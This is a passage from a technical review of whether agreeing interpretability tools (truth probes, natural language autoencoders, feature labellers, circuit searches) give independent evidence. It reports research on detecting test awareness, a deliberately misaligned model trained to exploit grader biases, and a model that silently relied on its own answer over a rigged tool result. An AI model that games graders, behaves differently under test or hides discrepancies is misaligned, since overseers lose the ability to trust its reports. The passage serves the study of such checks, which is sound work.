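With the usual cut-off of 50%, both models in a pair answered yes to 30.2% of false claims. Much of this agreement came from models answering yes too readily. To make the comparison fairer, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's cut-off until its answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. They averaged the results over 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

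| | Answers | Mass-mean probes | Answers | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

(Each column of answers uses cut-offs matched to the probe on its right.)

Probes reduced false agreement by about a third, and nearly all of the reduction was in the part that depends only on accuracy. The average correlation between errors was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched answers, a difference that could be due to chance. For logistic probes, the correlation was clearly higher than for answers, by 0.12.

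The lower rate is still useful, because false agreement weakens the evidence whatever causes it. But the improvement varied by dataset. Mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, made no detectable difference on Geometry of Truth, and did slightly worse than reading answers on BoolQ.

The comparison also favoured the probes, because they had learned from labelled claims, while the models answered without examples or step-by-step reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues point out that labels could have improved the answers only slightly, because each answer is a single probability and training could only move its cut-off. That is true of one-word answers, but a model that reasoned before answering might have closed some of the gap in accuracy.

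Labelling mistakes could have made the probes' errors look more alike than they were, since two accurate probes would both seem wrong about a mislabelled claim. But the probes' errors were more correlated than the answers' errors by the widest margin on Geometry of Truth, which has almost no labelling mistakes, and less correlated than the answers' errors on TruthfulQA, which has the most. Training both probes in a pair on the same examples could also have raised the correlation. When the researchers trained them on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes, and false agreement stayed the same. False agreement also hardly changed when the probes read a middle layer instead of the last one.

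The probes were probably not just learning the task by themselves, which is the problem control tasks are meant to detect. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on statements about animals and got an AUROC of 1.0 on a trained Llama model, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the same model with random weights.

### Why a different family helps so little

Choosing two models from different families made their probes' errors less correlated. The average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 with logistic ones. Yet false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic ones.

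Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the formula, they both accept the same false claim in 9.8% of cases. This would be 4% if their errors were independent, and the correlation adds 5.8 percentage points. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces false agreement to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, false agreement returns to 9.8%, so a modest loss of accuracy cancels the whole benefit of the lower correlation.

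Something similar affected the study, because two of its five families contained only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison with the other three families, which made the error rates nearly equal. The correlation still fell, from 0.36 to 0.30 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.38 with logistic ones. False agreement fell by about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic ones. When the researchers also required the two models to be of similar size, neither the correlation nor false agreement differed reliably, though only 72 combinations were left.

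False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. The pair with the least correlated errors did not always have the lowest rate. On Geometry of Truth, its rate was 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were weaker.

Panels of language models that compare written responses show the same trade-off. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Its members had an average error correlation of 0.56, and its majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones had a correlation of 0.19, and so a higher effective number of votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often than the first panel, at 71.3% compared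 with 68.0%. Someone choosing a second reader therefore needs to measure both its accuracy and how its errors overlap with the first reader's.

### Checking an answer against the same model's activations

Gorbett and colleagues compared answers with answers and probes with probes, but they don't report how often a model's answer and a probe on its activations accept the same false claim. People who want to use a probe to check what a model says about itself need that comparison.

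They do report whether a probe adds information beyond the model's answer. For each model, they took the half of the claims it was most confident about and compared how well the probe and the model's confidence distinguished true from false claims. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these confident answers were wrong, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of the model's confidence by 0.18 for the median model with mass-mean probes and by 0.30 with logistic probes. On IMDB, BoolQ and RTE, the gain was mostly small.

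*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar benefit for questions about financial documents. When a model gave the same answer in all eight attempts, a probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single signal from the output. The probe's AUROC dropped by 0.07 to 0.16 on a different set of financial questions.

A probe can therefore catch some confident mistakes, but it tends to miss those that come from an association with the person or thing named in the sentence. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may write that he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete factual sentences. To identify such errors, they blocked information about the named person or thing from reaching the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's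 predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on an association with that name.

About 16% of the Llama model's mistakes were of this kind, and its internal activity during them closely resembled its activity when it recalled a correct fact. Existing detectors distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other mistakes. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. If so, a model's answer and a probe on its activations will often agree on a learned falsehood. A falsehood learned by two models could also mislead the probes on both, which would help explain the correlated errors, but the study did not compare errors between models.

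### Mistakes that contradictions reveal

All of these measurements require claims whose truth is known, but people can look for contradictions without them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, so at least one valuation had to be wrong, even if nobody could say which.

Gorbett and colleagues apply this idea to shared mistakes. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is less than 72, and the other that it is greater. They then ask both readers about each claim separately. If both readers accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor. False agreement can't be lower than this floor, and calculating the floor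 doesn't require an answer key.

In their example, two readers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both readers accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers are consistent and the mistake can't be detected from them.

Suppose that in 80 of the remaining 90 pairs both readers accept only the true claim, and that in the last 10 there is no claim they both accept. Someone without the answer key sees 6 joint contradictions and 84 pairs with consistent agreement. The false agreement rate is 6% if all 84 agreements are correct and 90% if all 84 are mistaken. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone can't narrow this range, because swapping which claim is true in any of the 84 pairs changes whether the readers are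 right but leaves their verdicts the same.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, puts the general point simply. If two experts disagree on a test, they can't both have full marks, but if they agree on everything, no score is ruled out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the equivalent for judges who give numerical scores. Write $s_j$ for judge $j$'s score, $q$ for the true quality of a response and $e_j$ for the judge's error. Then for any number $h$,

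$$s_j = q + e_j = (q+h) + (e_j-h)$$

If every judge gives a response 7 out of 10, the response may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 4 and all the judges are 3 points too generous. Comparing them with one stronger judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because any error in the stronger judge's scores looks like an error shared by all the others.

The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends heavily on the readers. With the usual cut-off, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement between models' answers, depending on the dataset, because models that say yes too readily often accept both claims. After Gorbett and colleagues matched the cut-offs to those of the probes, the range was 30% to 78%. However, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that five models leaned towards "no". Such models would rarely accept both claims, so their floor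 would be low even if they shared many mistakes.

Probes trained on both claims of each pair learn to give consistent answers. On BoolQ, the floor accounted for only 5% of the false agreement between mass-mean probes trained this way. In 73% of the cases, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Training them on only one claim from each pair raised the floor's share to 20%. A low floor can therefore mean that two readers share few mistakes, or just that each reader answers consistently within a pair.

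### Estimating errors from agreement

Some statistical methods estimate how accurate readers are from how often they agree. In a simple case, two readers are equally accurate, both do better than chance, and they disagree on 18% of claims. If their errors are independent, each is wrong on 10% of claims, because $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and both are wrong on 1%. But they would also disagree on 18% of claims if each were wrong on 20% and their errors had a correlation of 0.44. Both would then be wrong on 11%. Choosing between these estimates therefore requires an assumption about whether the errors are independent.

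The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, uses more detailed patterns of agreement, but it also assumes conditional independence. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) states the same assumption and suggests that advisers who did not communicate might come close to meeting it. However, language models can make the same mistakes without communicating. Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement, but on IMDB the true rate exceeded it for about two thirds of model pairs. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the method was right on 70.7% of sentence pairs, slightly less than a simple majority vote.

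Newer methods allow for dependence between judges. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors that influence several judges at once, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models links between judges directly. Both make more realistic assumptions about how errors are related, but the judges' verdicts can't fully confirm those assumptions.

When two probes agree, their confidence can help show whether they are both wrong. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its cut-off. About 23% of the claims in the least certain tenth were false agreements, compared with 10% of jointly accepted claims overall. This ranking helps people decide which agreements to review, but it wouldn't catch mistakes that both probes made with high confidence. A classifier trained on known false agreements did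 better with mass-mean probes, with an AUROC of 0.82, but this fell to 0.64 on datasets it hadn't seen.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. The sample doesn't need to be perfect. When they reversed up to 10% of the sample's labels, the measured correlation only changed from 0.208 to 0.226.

### Opposite claims about a network's internals

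Gorbett and colleagues didn't build complement pairs for claims about what happens inside a network, so we can only infer how well they would work there. The logic should still apply if exactly one claim in each pair is true. "The model represents that it is being tested" and "The model does not represent that it is being tested" meet this condition, provided that researchers define precisely what counts as representing it. Vague descriptions don't meet it, because an activation could relate to both assessment and ordinary work, so a reader could correctly accept both descriptions.

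The nearest existing practice is probably one that Donnelly and colleagues used with their Activation Oracles. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", repeated the question with the options reversed, and averaged the results. This reduces any preference for the option mentioned last. To get a consistency floor, they would instead have to count how often the oracle changed its answer. The two options also aren't strict opposites, since a model might represent neither.

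Oracles are otherwise well suited to questions with a fixed set of answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles partly on yes-or-no questions about activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that were hiding a secret word. All four were more accurate when choosing from a list of 20 words than when answering freely.

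An oracle can also be consistent without reading anything from the activations. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked a model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and used an oracle to read its choice. The oracle identified the choice in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, but in only 2 when the oracle was asked what answer the model would give. Given activations from unrelated text, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. An oracle with a default like this could accept "The model will say drive" and reject "The model will say walk" whatever the activations contained. Two oracles with the same default would agree without contradicting themselves, and their floor would be zero. Testing them on unrelated activations, as Jo did, would reveal the shared default.

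An ordinary probe for test awareness can't be checked for contradictions, because it gives each prompt one score, and a high score for "being tested" is automatically a low score for "not being tested". Researchers could train a separate probe to detect when the model represents a real user, and look for prompts that score high on both. But a model might represent both possibilities at once, in which case the two high scores would not be a mistake.

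Strict opposites are easiest to write for claims about interventions, such as the claim that removing an attention head lowers the model's preference for the right answer by more than 10%. Researchers can settle those claims by making the intervention and measuring the result, so they don't need a consistency floor. A consistency floor would be most useful for claims about what an activation represents, but strict opposites are much harder to write for those.

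## Do explainer models trained on the same texts confirm each other?

Most explainer models write free-form descriptions, which are harder to check for contradictions than yes-or-no answers, so people tend to confirm a description by looking for a second one that matches it. A match is weaker evidence if both explainers learned to write from the same texts, much as Avery's six tests were weaker evidence because they all used one purified substance. This concern applies in practice to natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 and uses in its safety audits, because they first learn to describe activations from summaries that Claude wrote.

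### From an activation to words and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and outputs a list of numbers. The closer this list is to the original activation, the better the passages score.

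Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training begins with examples from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a text cut off at a random point and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the target's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude sees only the text, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to write what Claude would write about a passage.

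The second stage uses no summaries. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely reproduce those activations. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the first stage.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

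$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt version and $\bar h$ the average activation. The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one. Anthropic's autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

A description can score well without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two claims: that a state is active on words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first claim alone, so the second could be false without lowering the score.

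Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for the starting summaries "deliberately leads the witness", since it asks Claude to imagine what a model is thinking. They add that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. Claude's style of short paragraphs under bold headings lasted until the end of training.

### Checks that don't rely on the verbalizer

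Anthropic's researchers tested several descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 in other ways, and these checks differ in how much they share with the explainer.

In one case, the model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at the line break. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

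The reconstructor was trained on the same summaries as the verbalizer, so it isn't an independent check on the wording. But the target model wrote the rhyme, so the verbalizer's learned patterns couldn't have produced it. A more serious problem is that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made the model write "mouse" even if it hadn't planned a rhyme.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Researchers told the model in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that the result shows a belief. The edit may have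 worked like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised.

The methods used in the language-switching case had less in common. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached "vodka", the first plausible cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but not the replies, and they later found such examples.

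The training data is independent of the verbalizer and Claude's summaries, so it is good evidence about why the model switched languages. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate. Mismatched examples could produce Russian replies even if the early activations did not represent the user as Russian, and an engineer might have suspected mismatched examples from the replies alone.

In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which estimates how dictionary features affect an output. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature was active while the model was still reading the problem, and the model attended more to the early answer than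 to the tool's result. The graph is calculated without the starting summaries, so this agreement is some evidence for the descriptions. But the descriptions also mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer, and the graph provides no evidence about that.

For the testing claim, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 real evaluations, including 7 on which the model never said it was being tested. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness changed the share of flagged transcripts as expected, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

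Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded the same way to all of these changes. They are right, so the three successful checks did little to rule out the most obvious rival explanation.

### Claims that recur from token to token

Some evidence supports Anthropic's practice of trusting claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared for earlier tokens. The recurring claims were more often true. This makes sense if invented details vary from one activation to the next while the subject of the passage stays the same.

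Torrielli and colleagues found something similar for Activation Oracles. When an oracle gave open-ended answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated indicator of whether it was correct. Tuning this measure required only five secret words with known answers.

Looking for repeated claims still can't reveal a verbalizer's fixed habits. Anthropic tested only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Recurring claims about what the model is thinking may or may not be more reliable.

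### Explainers that started from false summaries

If the starting summaries have a lasting effect, two explainers could agree because both learned the same thing from Claude. In 2026, researchers tested this by changing the summaries. They used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. After the first stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the second stage. The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries in a way that would be hard to remove. After 100 steps, only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.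 At the end, 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, and none of these showed any affection for it.

In the third experiment, the researchers changed the content by asking Claude for statements that were related to the text but entirely false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

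| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The explainer that started from false summaries almost caught up with the ordinary explainer on reconstruction, but more than 99% of its claims were still false. Reconstruction training made its claims very slightly more plausible and the ordinary explainer's claims much less plausible.

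The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions work so well. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie, and that word may provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which deals with the last token, reached 0.67. Second, the falsehoods vary with the text. If texts about textile workshops reliably lead to claims about Portuguese fishermen, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese fishermen" as meaning "textile workshop".

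Whether training removes an inherited error therefore seems to depend on whether the error varies with the text. A remark about Carthage is the same for every activation, so it takes up limited space without helping the reconstructor, and training removes it. A mistake that varies with the text can help, so there is little training pressure to remove it. Anthropic's own results fit this account. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

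If Claude habitually described strange, high-stakes dialogues as safety tests in its summaries, the phrase "safety test" would distinguish those dialogues from other text and so help to rebuild the activations. The habit could therefore survive in explainers trained from those summaries. Two such explainers would both report a safety test and have good reconstruction scores. Training them on different target models wouldn't remove the shared habit.

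Different starting summaries would make agreement between the explainers more convincing, but they wouldn't remove every shared source of error. The researchers printed both explainers' descriptions of a passage about squats and thigh exercises. Both mentioned rehabilitation, upper-body exercise and exercising at home, none of which was in the passage. One explainer had started from ordinary summaries and the other from false ones, so these details probably came from Qwen, which was both the target model and the starting point for the two explainers. The details might be true of the activation if Qwen associates squats with rehabilitation. One example can't settle this, but it shows why a description that is wrong about the text may still be right about the network.

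### How far the result carries over

The experiment used one small, rather old model and a small dataset. Anthropic's explainer for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, although its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named things and 24% for details. The percentages aren't strictly comparable with the experiment's, because Anthropic used a different judge and sorted the claims by type, but better reconstruction clearly doesn't guarantee more accurate claims.

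*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ordinary training on three open models. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of the claims in the explainers' descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. A measure combining this share with a count of writing faults rose as reconstruction improved in all three models, whereas Anthropic had found that its explainers' rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Descriptions can evidently contain a lot of information about an activation even when most of their claims are unsupported.

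The similar scores of 0.68 and 0.70 might also overstate how alike the two explainers are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained feature dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variation in its activations. Nearly all of that variation lay along a single direction, and the dictionaries missed 33% of the rest. Natural language autoencoders rescale every activation to the same length, which probably reduces the problem, but two explainers could still get similar scores because both capture the part of the activations that is easy to capture.

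Explainers with the same starting summaries don't always agree. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained each of their designs three times with different random seeds. One of their tests measured whether the descriptions revealed that Qwen3-8B had silently invented a fact. The results varied so much between seeds that they decided not to use this test to compare designs. Training several explainers can average out this variation, but not an error they all learned from Claude.

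Bazzani and Mossing also tried to correct false claims directly. During a short final phase of training, a language model rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Applying the reward throughout training made them vague and hedged. This would make comparisons between explainers less useful, since vague descriptions agree too easily.

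### Swapping the model that labels features

Labels for dictionary features have a similar problem, because language models both write and score them.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared labels by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, with Gemini Flash as the scorer for both. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so 1 would mean that every feature kept its score. When the scorer had to pick out whole passages on which a feature was active, reliability after swapping the explainer was 0.75 for one target model and 0.85 for the other. When the researchers instead drew a new random sample of example texts, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07.

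The two explainers therefore seem to have produced similar scores largely because they worked from the same examples. A researcher who doubts a label would probably learn more by giving the same explainer new examples than by giving another company's model the old ones. On a harder task, judging individual tokens, reliability was poor even when only the explainer changed (0.30 and 0.13). The wording of the labels stayed similar under every change, even those that moved the scores a great deal, so similar wording doesn't reliably show that a label is good.

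A shared scorer can also make explainers more alike. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both explaining and scoring. They compared Delphi, a standard labelling program, with an agent that could run its own experiments on a feature. Across 27 features, the two methods' scores correlated at 0.81 and averaged 84% and 82%. Some of that correlation must come from certain features being easier to describe. But Parkhamchuk and Payne noticed that, as they revised the agent's instructions, it drifted towards Delphi's style because that style scored higher.

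Human experts wrote labels for the same features and averaged only 68%. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That label scored 59% at detecting passages that activate the feature, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. About 15% of the features they examined were better described by their effect on the model's next word than by the text that activates them, and every automated method described these wrongly. Here agreement between the methods reflected a shared weakness, because none of them was rewarded for describing effects.

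Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small scorer trained on the example texts without labels reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels.

Another way to judge a new label is to compare it with an existing one. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a label from a feature's direction, without seeing any example texts. They took their training labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of mostly machine-written labels, and measured how often the model's labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version agreed on 52%, 56% and 81% of three test sets, compared with 1% to 3% before training. The model never saw these features in training, so it can't have memorised their labels and must be getting something from the directions.

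Still, if Neuronpedia's labels are consistently wrong in some way, a model that learns the error will score higher than one that avoids it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may inherit such errors and that agreement doesn't establish correctness. In one of their examples, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model's is "forever". The feature is consistently most active on the word "forever", so the model's label is arguably better.

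### When a model explains itself

One way to improve an explainer is to build it from the target model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained several models to describe what activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column of the table gives the similarity between the trained models' descriptions and Neuronpedia's labels. The last column is for descriptions of whole activations, and gives the correlation between the activity a description predicts and the true activity.

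| Explainer | Similarity to existing labels (out of 100) | Correlation for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its activations aligned to the target's | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.21 |

Models closely related to the target did about as well as the target itself, while a much larger Llama and a model from another company did worse, especially on whole activations. Explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The middle column has the same weakness as Meng's test, because the existing labels are machine-written. Li, Guo and colleagues have firmer evidence from another task, in which explainers predicted the effect of patching Qwen3-8B's activations and their predictions were checked against the actual results.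 Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64% of cases and Llama in 54%.

This advantage could make the explainer less independent, because a copy of the target also has the target's knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied explainers that are given a model's activations and asked questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama explaining Llama, one method averaged 64%, the same as Llama averaged when it read the original text and answered the question. The explainer might therefore have been recovering the text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. In further tests, explainers that knew something the target didn't often gave their own answer as though it came from the target.

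When the explainer is a copy of the target, such guesses usually turn out right, which makes them hard to detect. Suppose a verbalizer works out from an activation that the prompt was a strange request about uranium, then infers that this looks like a safety test. A copy of the target would draw the same conclusion the target would if it considered the question, even if the target never considered it. Two copies would both draw that conclusion, so their agreement wouldn't show that the target had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer that sees only a single activation is less able to add inferences like this.

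Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model contains evidence on both sides. The model had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it. The verbalizer started as a copy of this model, and its descriptions sometimes named the study even though none of the autoencoder's training texts mentioned it, so the name might have come from the verbalizer's memory instead of the activation. However, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of biased grading. Memory alone wouldn't explain the difference between layers, so at least some of the content probably depended on the activations.

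An explainer from another model family would be less likely to share the target's assumptions, but it may be too inaccurate to help. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had Ministral, a model from another developer, read Llama's activations. The better of their two methods scored between 0% and 20% on six kinds of fact, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama was the explainer.

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations balance. In it, a copy of the target accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its acceptance of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 9. The correlations below apply to true and false claims separately.

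| Second explainer | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correlation with the first | Likelihood ratio when both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the target | 90% | 10% | 0.7 | 12 |
| A fairly good outsider | 75% | 25% | 0.2 | 14 |
| A poor outsider | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 8 |

Agreement from the fairly good outsider adds slightly more evidence than agreement from the second copy, even though the outsider makes far more mistakes. When the poor outsider agrees, the evidence is a little weaker than the first explainer's verdict alone. An explainer that reads another model family's activations currently looks closer to the last row, although Li, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that aligning the two models' activations first would help.

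Explainers that share the target's knowledge should at least help predict its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by giving an agent a transcript and asking it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The agent could also consult an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a labelled feature dictionary. Bazzani and Mossing report that such tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Another possibility is that the explainers mostly describe the text, which the agent could already read, in which case their agreement would add nothing either.

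## Do circuit and feature methods reach the same result?

Circuit searches and feature dictionaries work directly from a network's components and activations, so they avoid the biases that explainer models learn from shared texts. But running either method twice often produces different results, and then there is no agreement to support an explanation.

Most of the evidence on circuits comes from the indirect-object task. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small usually gets this right, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which of its attention heads are responsible. Programs now automate this search. They treat the model as a set of components whose outputs pass to one another through connections, and they keep the connections that matter for the task.

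Overlap here is again Jaccard similarity, but computed over connections instead of attention heads. It is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

### One task, 7,561 settings

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would write compatible documents if they used the same tool on the same model with different settings.

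Mahale varied seven choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small: how the search scores a connection, how it ablates, which corrupted prompts it uses, how it measures a circuit's success, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts, and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. One scoring option crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

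The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%, and only about 1% of pairs had an overlap above 80%.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. It said whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and how many components take part. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the share of pairs with different statements is

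$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $F$ was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, described many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, described a few components, mainly in late layers. Standardising the measure of success would reduce $F$ to 59.4%, while standardising any other single choice would leave it above 70%.

### How much of this is about size

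These figures depend heavily on circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs can't overlap by more than 4%. The median of 4% therefore mostly reflects disagreement about circuit size, and is much weaker evidence about whether the searches found different things.

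Mahale's strictest control is more informative. It removes size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and compares only circuits with the same number of connections. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs.

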